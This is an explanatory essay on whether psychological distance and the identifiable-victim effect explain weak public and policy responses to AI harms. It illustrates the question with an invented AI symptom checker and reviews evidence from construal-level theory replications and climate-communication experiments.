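# Psychological distance, identifiable victims and the response to AI harms

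## The claim that abstract harms fail to move people, and what it assumes

Psychological distance is how far something seems from oneself in time, space, social relation or likelihood. Psychologists and economists have long used it to explain why societies respond weakly to some large dangers. They also cite a related observation, that people more readily help a person they can picture than people they know only as a number in a forecast. Some writers on artificial intelligence now explain weak responses to AI's harms in the same way, saying that the harms feel remote and have no victim people can picture. This explanation contains several claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

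Take an invented case. Forty million people a year use an AI symptom checker, a program that takes a description of an illness and advises whether to see a doctor. Now and then it sends someone with a dangerous condition back to bed, and its net effect is to raise each user's risk of dying that year by 1 in 200,000. The expected toll is

40,000,000 × 1/200,000 = 200 deaths a year.

If the deaths are independent, chance moves the yearly count by about 14 either way (the square root of 200), so in nineteen years out of twenty it will fall between roughly 170 and 230. Yet nobody could tell which deaths the tool had caused. Suppose 320,000 of the users would have died in an ordinary year anyway. Chance alone shifts a total of that size by some 570, so the extra deaths would be too few to detect in it. A doctor examining any one of them would find a heart attack or an infection of a kind that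 also kills people who never used the tool. An auditor might estimate the risk by running the tool on a very large number of old cases with known diagnoses, but that would give a rate and would not identify who had died.

Ruth Halloran, also invented, is a 52-year-old bus driver who typed in chest pain and was advised to try an antacid. She is in intensive care, and her daughter has shown the screenshots to a local television station. Removing the fault would do about two hundred times as much good as saving Halloran alone, but the evening news would probably lead with her story.

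Researchers call Halloran an identified victim, meaning a particular person already known to be harmed or at risk, whether or not anyone gives their name or picture. The 200 are statistical victims, people expected to be harmed, based on a rate or forecast, but whom nobody can single out. The tool's harm is diffuse, spread over so many people, with such a small chance of harm to each, that individual cases are hard to trace back to the tool.

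### Where the distinction comes from

The economist Thomas Schelling contrasted responses to one identified child and to a small rise in deaths in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) open *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* with the essay's best-known passage. When a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, people swamp the post office with nickels and dimes. But when people hear that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise a little, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks."

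This thought experiment changes several things at once. The girl is a child who needs a gift by a deadline, whereas helping the hospital patients requires a tax.

Schelling's essay was mainly about how to put a price on safety. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces that problem to an embarrassment at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In 1950 its analysts finished a computer study of how to bomb the Soviet Union. They had given the lives of aircrews zero weight because they saw no way to quantify them, so the study recommended using large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force, many of whose commanders were former pilots, was furious. RAND's economists then spent years on how to weigh lives against dollars, and Schelling, who worked there for a time, took up the question with a student, the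 former fighter pilot Jack Carlson.

Schelling left the worth of a life to moralists and asked what people would pay for a small cut in their own risk. Banzhaf gives the example of cleaner air that lowers the risk of early death by 1 in 500,000 for each of a million residents. It saves two lives in expectation, though each resident's chances improve by only 0.0002 percentage points. Such deaths do not arouse the dread that a particular death does. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) quotes Schelling on this point: "Most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death." The lack of dread makes it easier for economists to put a price on safety, but harder for anyone to raise the alarm about AI.

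People disagree about what the 200 deaths represent. In *The Rights of Statistical People* (2000), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling distinguishes two readings of a statistical life. It is either a life that somebody will lose, though nobody knows who, or only a sum of small risks and not a life at all. Heinzerling rejects the second reading because analysts who adopt it then discount statistical lives and adjust them for years of life lost, which makes sense only if they are lives. The choice matters for AI because forty million people who each bear a trivial risk might reasonably be unconcerned, so the complaint that 200 deaths get too little attention has force only if 200 people will actually die.

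### The argument in four premises

Applied to AI, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Many harms from AI are distant, diffuse or statistical.
2. Such harms arouse less concern than equal harms to people who are near or identified.
3. Concern drives support for policies, and action.
4. Legislators, officials and the leaders of AI laboratories react as ordinary people do.

Therefore abstract harms from AI get too little action.

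Few writers state the claim outright, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) come close in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how campaigners should talk about AI. They argue that warnings of human extinction fail to mobilise the public because people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth, and cannot connect the danger with their own experience. They think concrete cases do better, and that public pressure then moves policy. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, the themes of jobs and children showed the most potential to mobilise, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. However, the test measured reactions to wording, not whether people went on to vote or write to a legislator.

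The first premise, that AI harms are abstract, is the easiest to grant. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons why slow harms are harder to see than catastrophes. They lack a recognisable event. Their causes are tangled: if a user grows lonelier while relying on an AI assistant, the assistant may be a cause of the loneliness, a response to it, or both. And they are hard to measure, whereas an evaluator can copy a single dangerous answer, inspect it and score it. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites a similar legal argument that harms from AI, like harms to privacy and public health, may be latent, which makes them a poor fit for lawsuits after the event. But the premise holds for many harms, not all of them, since some have identifiable victims, such as Adam Raine, whose suicide the press linked to conversations with a chatbot.

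At least one experiment has tested premise 2 directly on AI. In that experiment, described in the forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about AI risk. Every story raised concern, and stories with individual victims raised it more than statistical ones did. The post attributes the gap to vividness. That explanation fits poorly with Jenni and Loewenstein's study, whose respondents thought it no more important to rescue an accident victim with a job and a family than one they knew nothing about.

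The argument depends on premise 3 more than it seems to. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but the public ranks AI low among important problems and no mass movement has formed. The concern people report to pollsters is evidently not enough; it has to outrank their other worries. Feeling close to a risk may not be enough either. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), an AI system helped people imagine a long-term risk as an episode in their own lives. The risks felt closer afterwards in both experiments, but the effect on attitudes was less consistent.

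Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, makes the usual assumption that policy-makers, like the public, tend to favour identified lives over statistical ones. One reason to doubt this is that officials have procedures that ordinary people lack. Heinzerling notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency valued a statistical life at $5.8 million in the late 1990s. At that value, the symptom checker's death toll amounts to $1.16 billion a year, and an official can act on that figure without feeling anything about it.

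The conclusion also contains a value judgement, since "too little" implies a standard for how much action a harm deserves. The conclusion could be true even if the argument for it failed. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves point to the power of the technology lobby, which would weaken AI regulation however vividly the public pictured the victims.

### Far away, unidentified, numerous, improbable

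Premise 2 runs together four properties that a harm can have separately. The symptom checker can be altered to show each one.

If all 40 million users lived on the other side of the world from the company's managers, or if the deaths came twenty years after the bad advice, there would still be 200 deaths, just as likely, and the victims would be just as anonymous. Construal-level theory, an account of how distance makes thinking more abstract, deals with these changes in distance. In this theory, unlikelihood is also a kind of distance, which is one source of the confusion.

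Identification is harder to isolate. Suppose a faulty update will give fatal advice to exactly 200 accounts, which the software will pick at random on Monday night. Until then, the victims are statistical. By Tuesday morning their account numbers are in a log that nobody has opened, and there is still time to warn everyone. As far as anyone can tell, each user's chance of being on the list is still 1 in 200,000, but the victims are now particular people. Small and Loewenstein built their experiments on this method of selecting people without revealing who they are, which they regard as a very weak form of identification.

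Opening the log also changes much else. The holder of account 31,407,112 has a name, perhaps a photograph, and a risk close to certainty. Jenni and Loewenstein list four things that tend to come with an identified victim: vivid detail; certainty of harm; a high share of those at risk (one out of one, against 200 out of 40 million); and a decision made after the dangerous event instead of before it. These are logically linked, so no experiment can vary all four independently. The identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to give more help to an identified victim than to statistical ones, could therefore be any of several effects.

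Heinzerling doubts that it matters much whether victims are identified. When someone put cyanide in Tylenol painkiller capsules in 1982, nobody knew who would swallow the next one, but this did not weaken the response. City dwellers walk past homeless people whose faces they can see. Heinzerling suspects that the response depends on whether people identify *with* the victim. These examples are anecdotes, and the Tylenol case also involved a crime and a danger to anyone who might take a painkiller, but they show that people do not always neglect unidentified victims.

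Shrinking the user base to 400,000 while keeping each person's risk the same changes only the number of victims, from 200 deaths a year to two. Psychic numbing is the weakening of feeling per victim as the number of victims rises, and *Valuing life* goes as far as to say "The more who die, the less we care." That claim is about how people respond to a count, so it would apply just as well to 200 neighbours whose names everyone knew.

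Improbability is the most ambiguous of the four, because a harm can be improbable for each person and close to certain for the group. With the symptom checker, any given user will almost surely be fine, but about 200 will almost surely die. Another tool might work perfectly except for a flaw with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 200,000 users at once. The expected yearly toll is again 200, and each user's yearly risk is again 1 in 200,000, but in 999 years out of 1,000 nobody dies. *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) argues that for the same number of statistical lives at stake, people usually take more care over the predictable deaths. The victims are equally unidentified in both cases, so identification cannot explain the difference.

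Debates about AI seldom distinguish between these. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that a story needs someone to rescue, and that extinction leaves nobody to rescue because it is total. It credits this idea to Trippenbach and colleagues, whose own point was about a lack of personal experience. In one respect extinction is the opposite of a statistical harm, because if it came soon, every person now alive would be a victim. It differs from losing a job in its scale, its disputed probability and its lack of precedent, and a message test that compares the two themes cannot show which of these differences put people off.

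### Reading the experiments

Much of the evidence on premises 2 and 3 comes from experiments, so a few statistical terms recur. An effect size, written *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. A *d* of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large. In Small and Loewenstein's laboratory game, students who had kept $10 could share it with a student who had lost $10. They gave $3.42 on average if they had already drawn the loser's number and $2.12 if they were about to draw it. The standard deviation was about $2.19, so *d* is 1.30/2.19, or roughly 0.6.

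An effect size depends on the comparison. The simulations in *The As-If Machine* raised felt closeness by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with a story by an expert, and by 0.80 and 0.90 compared with writing about an unrelated topic.

A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For the $10 game, with 76 students, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.1, or from almost no effect to a very large one. This interval is probably too narrow, because the experimenters assigned students to conditions in whole groups of ten.

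Replication means running a study again with new participants, ideally many more. In a preregistered study, researchers publicly fix their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data, so they cannot pick whichever analysis works. Publication bias is the tendency of journals and researchers to publish successes and shelve failures, and it does the most damage when samples are small. With two groups of about 38 people, a difference must reach roughly 0.46 standard deviations to pass the usual test for ruling out chance. If the true effect were 0.2, every study of that size that passed in the right direction would report an effect more than twice as large, and a reader who saw only those studies could not tell. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) and Small and Loewenstein (2003) worked before preregistration became common in psychology.

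## Psychological distance and abstract thinking

Premise 2 needs a reason why a distant harm would arouse less concern than a near one. The most influential candidate is construal-level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman have developed since 1998. A construal is a mental representation of something, and its level is how abstract or concrete it is. The theory links distance to abstraction, and abstraction to judgement.

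### From distance to judgement

People directly experience only themselves, the here and now, and what is really happening. Each of the four kinds of psychological distance is a distance from that point. Next year is more distant than tomorrow, and for a New Yorker, Los Angeles is more distant than Manhattan. A person with different tastes and a different background is more distant than someone similar, and an event with a 5 per cent chance is more distant than one with a 95 per cent chance. Because all four distances start from the same point, the theory predicts that they will affect thinking in similar ways.

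People are predicted to think more abstractly about things that are psychologically more distant, keeping the central features and dropping the incidental ones. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, give the example of a piece of pie, which one can think of as a homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust or simply as a dessert. They say the mind might work this way because somebody planning for next year cannot yet know the details, so it helps to think in terms that will still apply when the details change. For example, "play some music" makes sense in almost any place or decade, whereas "play a CD" is a useless request to someone who owns no CDs.

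In the theory, an option's desirability is a high-level feature and its feasibility is a low-level one. Because distance is supposed to make people think more abstractly, it should lead them to care more about whether something is worth doing and less about whether it is easy. Soderberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated their willingness to sign up for promotional campaigns. As the campaigns became less likely to take place, willingness rose for the desirable ones and fell for the convenient ones.

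Each link in this chain needs its own evidence, because in a simple linear chain the effects multiply. Suppose that moving an event from tomorrow to next year raises abstraction by 0.5 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of abstraction shifts some judgement by 0.4. Distance then shifts the judgement by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through abstraction. If the move raises abstraction by only 0.08 standard deviations, the shift is about 0.03, which is too small to notice. Most of the dispute over the theory is about how much distance raises abstraction.

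### The Behavior Identification Form

The usual way to measure abstraction is a questionnaire that the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1989 to study differences between individuals. The Behavior Identification Form has 25 everyday activities, each with two descriptions, and people pick the one they prefer. For "locking a door" the choice is between

- putting a key in the lock, and
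- securing the house.

People choose between two descriptions of each action, a concrete one of how a person does it and an abstract one of why. For example, brushing one's teeth is either "moving a brush around in one's mouth" or "preventing tooth decay". The score is the number of abstract descriptions a person picks. To test the theory, researchers ask some people to imagine doing the actions at a short distance and others at a long one, and compare the average scores.

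The Behavior Identification Form captures only one kind of abstraction, the preference for purposes over means, and not the use of broad categories, as in the pie example. But the alternatives look worse. Mac Giolla, Luke and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Measures of Mental Abstraction*, note that researchers have used dozens of measures and never properly validated most of them. Before running the largest test of the theory so far, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested five computer-administered measures by telling people to think abstractly or concretely. Only the Behavior Identification Form worked as intended. The instructions shifted its scores by 1.42 standard deviations, so if a distance experiment finds only a small difference in scores, an insensitive questionnaire is unlikely to be the reason.

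### Small studies and a large literature

Liberman and Trope reported the first test in 1998. They asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 of the activities either tomorrow or next year, and those who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions. The effect size was 0.92, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.18 to 1.66. In 2006 Kentaro Fujita and colleagues found a similar result for physical distance. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine having moved to a new apartment, either just under 3 miles away or over 3,000 miles away near Los Angeles. Students who imagined the distant apartment chose more of the abstract descriptions, with an effect size of 0.55 and an interval from 0.06 to 1.03.

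These samples were very small. With 16 people in each group, the 1998 experiment could detect a difference only if it was at least about 0.72 standard deviations.

Hundreds of experiments followed. Soderberg and colleagues pooled 125 studies of how distance affects abstraction and found an average effect of 0.475 (interval 0.405 to 0.545). Laboratories with no ties to Trope and Liberman found effects as large as theirs, and the effects had not shrunk over the years. However, the results were lopsided, which suggests publication bias. Without such bias, the estimates from small studies should fall on both sides of the true value, but too few fell below it. A standard correction, which fills in the results that seem to be missing, added 39 and cut the average to 0.299.

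Soderberg and colleagues kept the higher figure. They reasoned that crude measurement makes effects look too small and publication bias makes them look too large, so the two errors would partly offset each other. This was a guess, since nobody knew the size of either error. Alison Ledgerwood, a member of the team, has since revised her view. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (2021), she, Sánchez and Coleman write that the 2015 analysis probably overestimated the effect.

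Calderon and colleagues report that Maximilian Maier and others went further in 2024, reanalysing the same data with a method that combines several competing corrections for publication bias. The corrected estimate was close to zero. Maier's team also found far more positive results in the literature than studies with so little statistical power could have produced honestly or by luck. However, Sánchez and colleagues warn that small changes in the assumptions behind such corrections can change the estimate substantially. New data are needed to settle the question.

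Sánchez and colleagues ran a preregistered study with students at a Californian university. To keep the students attentive, they had each one enter the date one day or one year ahead, then spend a full minute imagining life at that time before filling in the form. They excluded students who got the date wrong or later misremembered which time they had imagined. Among the remaining 485, those who had imagined life a year ahead chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25, against 12.60 for those who had imagined the next day. This effect of 0.28 (0.10 to 0.46) is in the predicted direction but less than a third the size of the original. The paper also lists an unpublished 2009 study that found a small effect in the opposite direction. That study had 897 participants, far more than any other earlier study on the list.

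*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, describes a broader check of the literature by other researchers, who repeated 20 published studies chosen at random, each with two and a half times as many participants as the original. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average correlation was below 0.10, an effect of less than roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The random selection makes it hard to object that the researchers picked weak studies.

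### The multilab replication

Calderon and colleagues published their results in April 2026. Seventy-eight laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people, mostly students, in 15 languages. The project was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before data collection began.

If anything, the selection of studies favored the theory. The team screened 106 experiments and dropped any that had already failed to replicate or had not fully supported the theory. They chose the 1998 study by Liberman and Trope for distance in time and the study by Fujita and colleagues, the only one that qualified, for distance in space. They obtained the original materials for both and discovered that the published description of the apartment scenario did not match what participants had read. No study of social distance or likelihood met their criteria, so they adapted the same designs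 to these two distances.

Each participant went at random into one of four protocols, and within it into a near or a distant version:

- **Time.** Participants imagined doing 19 activities tomorrow or next year.
- **Space.** They imagined doing 13 activities in a new home, near their own city or near a distant one in the same country. In Gothenburg the choice was between Gothenburg itself and Kiruna, over 1,200 km away.
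- **Social relation.** They imagined another person doing all 25 activities. A British woman of 24 might read about Hannah, who is 26 and shares several of her interests, or about Paul, who is 44 and shares none.
- **Likelihood.** They imagined doing nine activities while helping a friend to move house, a move that would happen only if the friend got a job. The chance of that was 95 per cent or 5 per cent.

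The table gives the effect sizes with their 95 per cent intervals. A positive number means that distance made choices more abstract, as the theory predicts.

| Distance | Original study | Replication | Replication, adjusted for pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 (0.18 to 1.66) | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.19) |
| Space | 0.55 (0.06 to 1.03) | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.06) |
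| Social relation | none | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | 0.006 (−0.05 to 0.07) |
| Likelihood | none | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.07) |

Only time had an effect in the predicted direction that chance could not easily explain, and that effect was about an eleventh the size of the original. People who imagined next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 on average, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09, a difference of about one answer for every three people. A new experiment would need almost 5,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small, and the typical earlier study had 70. In a 2022 Replication Index blog post, *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack had predicted that the project might find a statistically significant effect but that it would be below 0.2.

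The effect of time was small on average, and its direction varied between activities. On five of the 19 activities, people shifted clearly towards the abstract description when they thought of next year, and on another five they shifted clearly towards the concrete one. If distance made thinking more abstract in general, the shifts should be in the same direction.

For social distance, people described Hannah's actions more abstractly than Paul's. The answer options explain this result, which otherwise looks like a refutation. Before the study began, a reviewer pointed out that the abstract descriptions also tend to be nicer. "Showing friendliness" is more flattering than "saying hello", and "showing moral courage" is more flattering than "saying 'no'". The team asked about 300 people to compare the options, and they found the abstract ones more pleasant by 0.75 standard deviations. The team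 then checked data from an earlier experiment on social distance, saw no sign that pleasantness had distorted it, and went ahead.

In the new data, people preferred the more pleasant description for someone like themselves, and that description was usually the abstract one. For activities whose two descriptions are equally pleasant, the estimated effect of social distance is 0.006. So the negative result isn't evidence that closeness makes people think abstractly, but the adjusted estimate doesn't support the theory either. The same adjustment slightly raises the estimated effect of distance in time, to 0.12.

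### The reply

Defenders of the theory replied in the same journal. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* argues that the replication fell short of established standards because many participants were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the language they read, and some translations lost the point of the original wording. It also argues that the manipulations of distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with pleasantness, and that the checks did not test the manipulations participants had received. The reply presents a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new replication, both of which show an effect of distance in time.

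Inattention cannot explain much of the drop from the original effect of 0.92 to 0.08. In the time protocol, 21.5 per cent of participants could not afterwards say whether they had been thinking of tomorrow, next year or some other date. If all of them had ignored the instruction and everyone else had shown the original effect, the average would still have been about 0.7. When Calderon and colleagues excluded them, the estimate stayed at 0.08, although the interval now just included zero (−0.004 to 0.17).

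The complaint about language has a similar problem. Independent translators checked each translation by putting it back into English, which catches wrong words better than lost nuances. But if poor translation had hidden a strong effect, the laboratories that worked in English should have found one, and Calderon and colleagues saw no sign that the effect varied with language or country. This comparison is weaker evidence about participants who read English as a second language at an English-speaking university, though there would have to be a great many of them to affect the result.

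The defenders have a point about the checks. To avoid relying on people's memory of their own instructions, the project asked each participant to rate the distance in a protocol they had not done. These ratings differed by between 0.98 and 1.98 standard deviations, which shows that people consider next year further off than tomorrow when asked, but not that they kept next year in mind while answering questions about toothbrushing and houseplants. Participants in the study by Sánchez and colleagues spent a full minute imagining, which may explain why its effect was larger.

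However, this defence also casts doubt on the 1998 experiment, which used essentially the same instructions as the time protocol. If those instructions are too weak to reveal the effect in nearly 3,000 people, they were too weak to reveal it in the original 32, and the original result was probably luck. Laboratories where the distances felt greater also didn't find larger effects.

The two sides disagree less about time than their tone suggests. Calderon and colleagues also found an effect of time in the predicted direction, so the reanalysis and the new study mainly bear on its size. A reanalysis chosen after the results are known deserves less weight than one planned beforehand, but a new study is the right way to respond. Given the results of the project and of Sánchez and colleagues, a fair guess is that imagining next year instead of tomorrow raises scores on this form by 0.1 to 0.3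 standard deviations, and the original estimate of 0.92 is no longer credible.

The replication is much harder to dismiss for the other three distances (space, social relation and likelihood). The reanalysis and the new study concern only time, and the intervals for the other three rule out anything but very small effects with the standard methods. This weakens the case for the theory's most ambitious idea, that the four distances are versions of the same thing. *Temporal, but neither social nor hypothetical, distance maps onto spatial distance*, a re-examination of earlier work on whether the four share a common basis, also casts doubt on that idea.

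Distance might affect kinds of abstraction that the form does not measure, or have stronger effects when people are deeply involved in what they are imagining. None of the 25 activities is dangerous to anyone, so these experiments do not show directly how people think about a remote harm. But people who use construal-level theory to explain the neglect of AI risks are relying on it as a general law of thought, and the best evidence for that law is now a small effect of time on answers to a questionnaire about activities such as household chores.

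### Why abstraction need not mean indifference

Even if the defenders are right that distance makes people think abstractly, it would not follow that distant harms arouse less concern. According to the theory, people who think abstractly attend to a thing's central features, and a harm can be one of them.

A manager at the company that makes the symptom checker might well be more concerned about the deaths if the next version comes out in five years than if it comes out on Monday. Just before a Monday release, she may be thinking about the wording of the antacid message, a failed test and the cost of a delay. Five years ahead, she has none of these details and may think of the product simply as a medical tool that must not kill its users. The theory predicts that distance will shift her attention from means to purposes, and safety is one of those purposes.

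The claim about desirability and feasibility has a similar implication. A law requiring independent audits of medical AI has an attractive aim, fewer deaths, but it also raises practical problems, such as who will do the audits and who will pay for them. The theory predicts that people will give the aim more weight and the problems less if the law takes effect in ten years rather than next month, so they should support it more. Support might then fall as the date approached, which would give campaigners reason to worry. But this pattern is nearly the opposite of the complaint that people ignore whatever is far away.

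Part of the confusion comes from the word "abstract". Writers on AI call a harm abstract when it is statistical or has no known victim, while in construal-level theory, thinking abstractly means thinking about essentials. A risk of 1 in 200,000 a year is abstract in the first sense, but it is also a precise detail, which a person thinking only about essentials would probably leave out. To conclude that distance causes indifference, one must also assume that thoughts about essentials move people less than thoughts about details, or that distance weakens concern in some other way, for instance because people care less about what happens later. Either assumption might be true, and climate researchers have looked for such effects directly, but neither follows from the theory.

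In 2008 Tal Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported that people judged wrongdoing more harshly when it was distant. They reasoned that distance makes people give more weight to moral principles and less to extenuating circumstances, so the theory's own supporters did not simply assume that distance makes people indifferent. Gong and Medin found the reverse in 2012, with harsher judgements of wrongdoing that was closer. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, tried to resolve the conflict with four larger studies. Distance in time made no consistent difference, but people judged acts more harshly when they were committed by those socially further from themselves, as in the 2008 report.

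## Whether making a risk feel close changes what people support

The failed replication by Calderon and colleagues suggests that distance may have little effect on how abstractly people think, but people might still do more about a risk that feels close to their own lives. If so, campaigners who want stronger AI laws should try to make the harms feel closer. This idea has been tried longest in climate communication, where guides have for years told scientists and officials to talk about floods and heat in the audience's own town.

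### How near people think climate change is

For *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, the psychologists van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) systematically searched the literature to see whether that advice has any basis. They collected representative opinion polls, surveys that measured both distance and action, experiments, and the guides themselves, according to Reynolds (2024) in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?*

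The polls suggest that most people don't need to be told that climate change is close. In 12 of the 27 polls, consistent majorities thought that it was already happening or would be within a few years, both in their country and in their local area. In a 1997 Gallup poll cited by Grist, an environmental news site, 48 per cent of respondents already thought that it had begun. But the answers depend on the wording. In one poll 76 per cent of Americans said that climate change was affecting their everyday life, while in a British poll only 21 per cent said that it had already affected them significantly.

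The belief that the public sees climate change as remote seems to rest partly on a misreading of a British study, "The Psychological Distance of Climate Change". Researchers have cited it more than 1,300 times, often as evidence for that belief, but according to Grist, more than half of the people in the study expected to see effects where they lived. Only 6 per cent of the guides that recommended talking about local impacts mentioned that the evidence for doing so was weak.

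It is less clear whether people who feel close to climate change do more about it. According to the publisher's press release, *Most people feel 'psychologically close' to climate change, find researchers* (2023), only nine of 26 studies found that they do, and some found the reverse. Reynolds mentions respondents who expected serious consequences for society but mild ones for themselves, and who strongly supported climate policies, particularly if they thought developing countries would suffer. These people apparently cared about the harm because it would fall on others. Of the 30 experiments that tried to make climate change feel closer, 25 did not show an increase in action.

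### A correlation that experiments do not reproduce

*Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of many studies. Pooling is better than counting successes and failures, which gives a study too small to detect an effect as much weight as one large enough to rule it out. In 40 studies that only measured distance and action (36,305 participants), people who felt more distant from climate change did less about it (a correlation of −0.24). In 34 experiments (57,855 participants), attempts to reduce that distance barely increased action (a correlation of 0.03, or about 0.06 standard deviations).

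Feeling that climate change is close and supporting action on it may go together without one causing the other. People who already care about the climate may be quicker to notice an unusual summer. People whose party dismisses the problem may tell a pollster both that it is remote and that they oppose a carbon tax.

But there is a duller possibility, which is that most messages barely change how close people feel. Suppose the whole correlation is causal, and a message raises felt closeness by a quarter of a standard deviation. Action should then rise by

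0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06 standard deviations,

which is what the experiments found. So the pooled result shows that the usual messages achieve very little, but it doesn't show that closeness itself has no effect.

Some evidence suggests that messages meant to make a risk feel closer can fail to do so. For *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016) wrote one text about the effects of climate change in Britain, with more than 20 references to places there, and another about its effects around the world. In a pilot study with 89 readers, those who read the British text rated climate change no closer than the others did. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues also found that presenting climate change as nearer in time or socially closer had inconsistent effects on how distant it felt. Langlais and colleagues report better results for experiments that changed several kinds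 of distance at once. Under the best conditions, the effect on people's stated intentions exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, though this analysis was exploratory.

### Fear and scepticism

Brügger, Morton and Dessai had a different reason to expect no overall effect. They argued from construal-level theory that nearness changes what people base their judgements on, not how much they want to act. They expected fear, as a concrete reaction to the immediate situation, to matter more when the risk is near, and scepticism about climate change, as a general belief, to matter more when the risk is far away.

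In the first experiment, 80 British psychology students read a short text about either the United Kingdom or the whole world. Average support for policies to cut emissions was almost the same in both groups, at 3.58 and 3.54 out of 5. Among students who had read about Britain, however, the more frightened ones thought harmful consequences more likely, and scepticism made no clear difference. Among those who had read about the world, sceptics thought the consequences less likely, and fear made no clear difference. Support for emission cuts partly followed this pattern. The British text raised support among the more fearful students but not among the less fearful.

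If this is right, a local message could work on some people and not others, and an average would hide the difference. But the evidence is thin. Eighty students are few for detecting such patterns, and the two groups answered different questions about risk, one about local dangers and the other about global ones. A sorting task meant to confirm that the British text made people think more concretely showed no difference. In a second experiment, Brügger and colleagues used videos to make some participants more afraid than others. The pattern reappeared for the fear people reported, but not for the fear the videos were meant to produce. Reported fear may therefore reflect something else, such as a long-standing concern about the environment.

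### Letters from 2050

Language models make it easy to write something much more personal than a text about Britain. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,000 American parents to read one of three messages about the year 2050. Some read a factual report in bullet points. Others read an AI-written letter from an unnamed person living in 2050. The rest read a letter written as if by their own child, which the AI had adapted to the child's name, age, gender and location.

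Every message had two versions, one set in a future where the public had supported a package of climate policies and one where it had rejected them. In the first version of a sample letter, 35-year-old Pat writes to Dad about getting married under trees planted in the 2030s. In the second, the wedding is indoors because the air is bad and the forest has burned down.

The letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but didn't make them more supportive of the policies. Compared with the report, the stranger's letter changed support by −0.01 on a seven-point scale (interval −0.20 to 0.18), and the child's letter changed it by −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14). The upper ends of these intervals are about 0.1 standard deviations, so any increase in support was small. The parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. About 46 per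 cent did after the report, 50 per cent after the stranger's letter and 51 per cent after the child's, differences that chance could easily explain.

Two results hint that the letters may have backfired. Parents who read them rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.3 to 0.4 points out of seven. After the researchers statistically controlled for empathy and several other reactions, reading the letters was also associated with lower support for the policies. This second result is weak evidence, because the researchers had not randomised those reactions, and the overall effect on support was about zero.

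The preregistered analysis included only the 1,654 parents who opened both versions of their message. The plan was for three groups of about 1,000, but only about 660 parents in the report group and 515 and 480 in the two letter groups met this condition. Those who remained in the letter groups may have been unusually interested in the subject, but that would make the letters look more effective than they were, so it is unlikely to explain why they failed. A more serious limitation is that the letters did not change the measures of felt distance. Like many earlier experiments, the trial shows that a moving message can fail, but it could not test what happens when a risk comes to feel closer.

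### Writing oneself into the risk

Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues at the University of Michigan made risks feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, published in October 2026, they report two preregistered experiments in which Americans wrote stories about their own lives with help from an AI system.

The experiment on science funding began with a form that asked about the participant's main health worry, finances, ways of coping with stress and typical Friday afternoon. A language model used the answers to write the opening of a story in which the participant needs a specialist but cannot get an appointment for 14 months. The hospital in the story has lost a federal training grant and now trains 40 per cent fewer specialists. The system also forecast how the delay would affect the participant and turned the forecast into a plot to guide its later suggestions.

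The participant then continued the story for about six minutes. When the participant paused, the system suggested the next few words, which they could accept with Tab or ignore. Participants accepted about one in six suggestions. Early testers had objected to suggestions that described what they were feeling, so the designers limited suggestions to events and physical details.

The satellite experiment worked the same way, except that its story was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts navigation, card payments and phone services for days.

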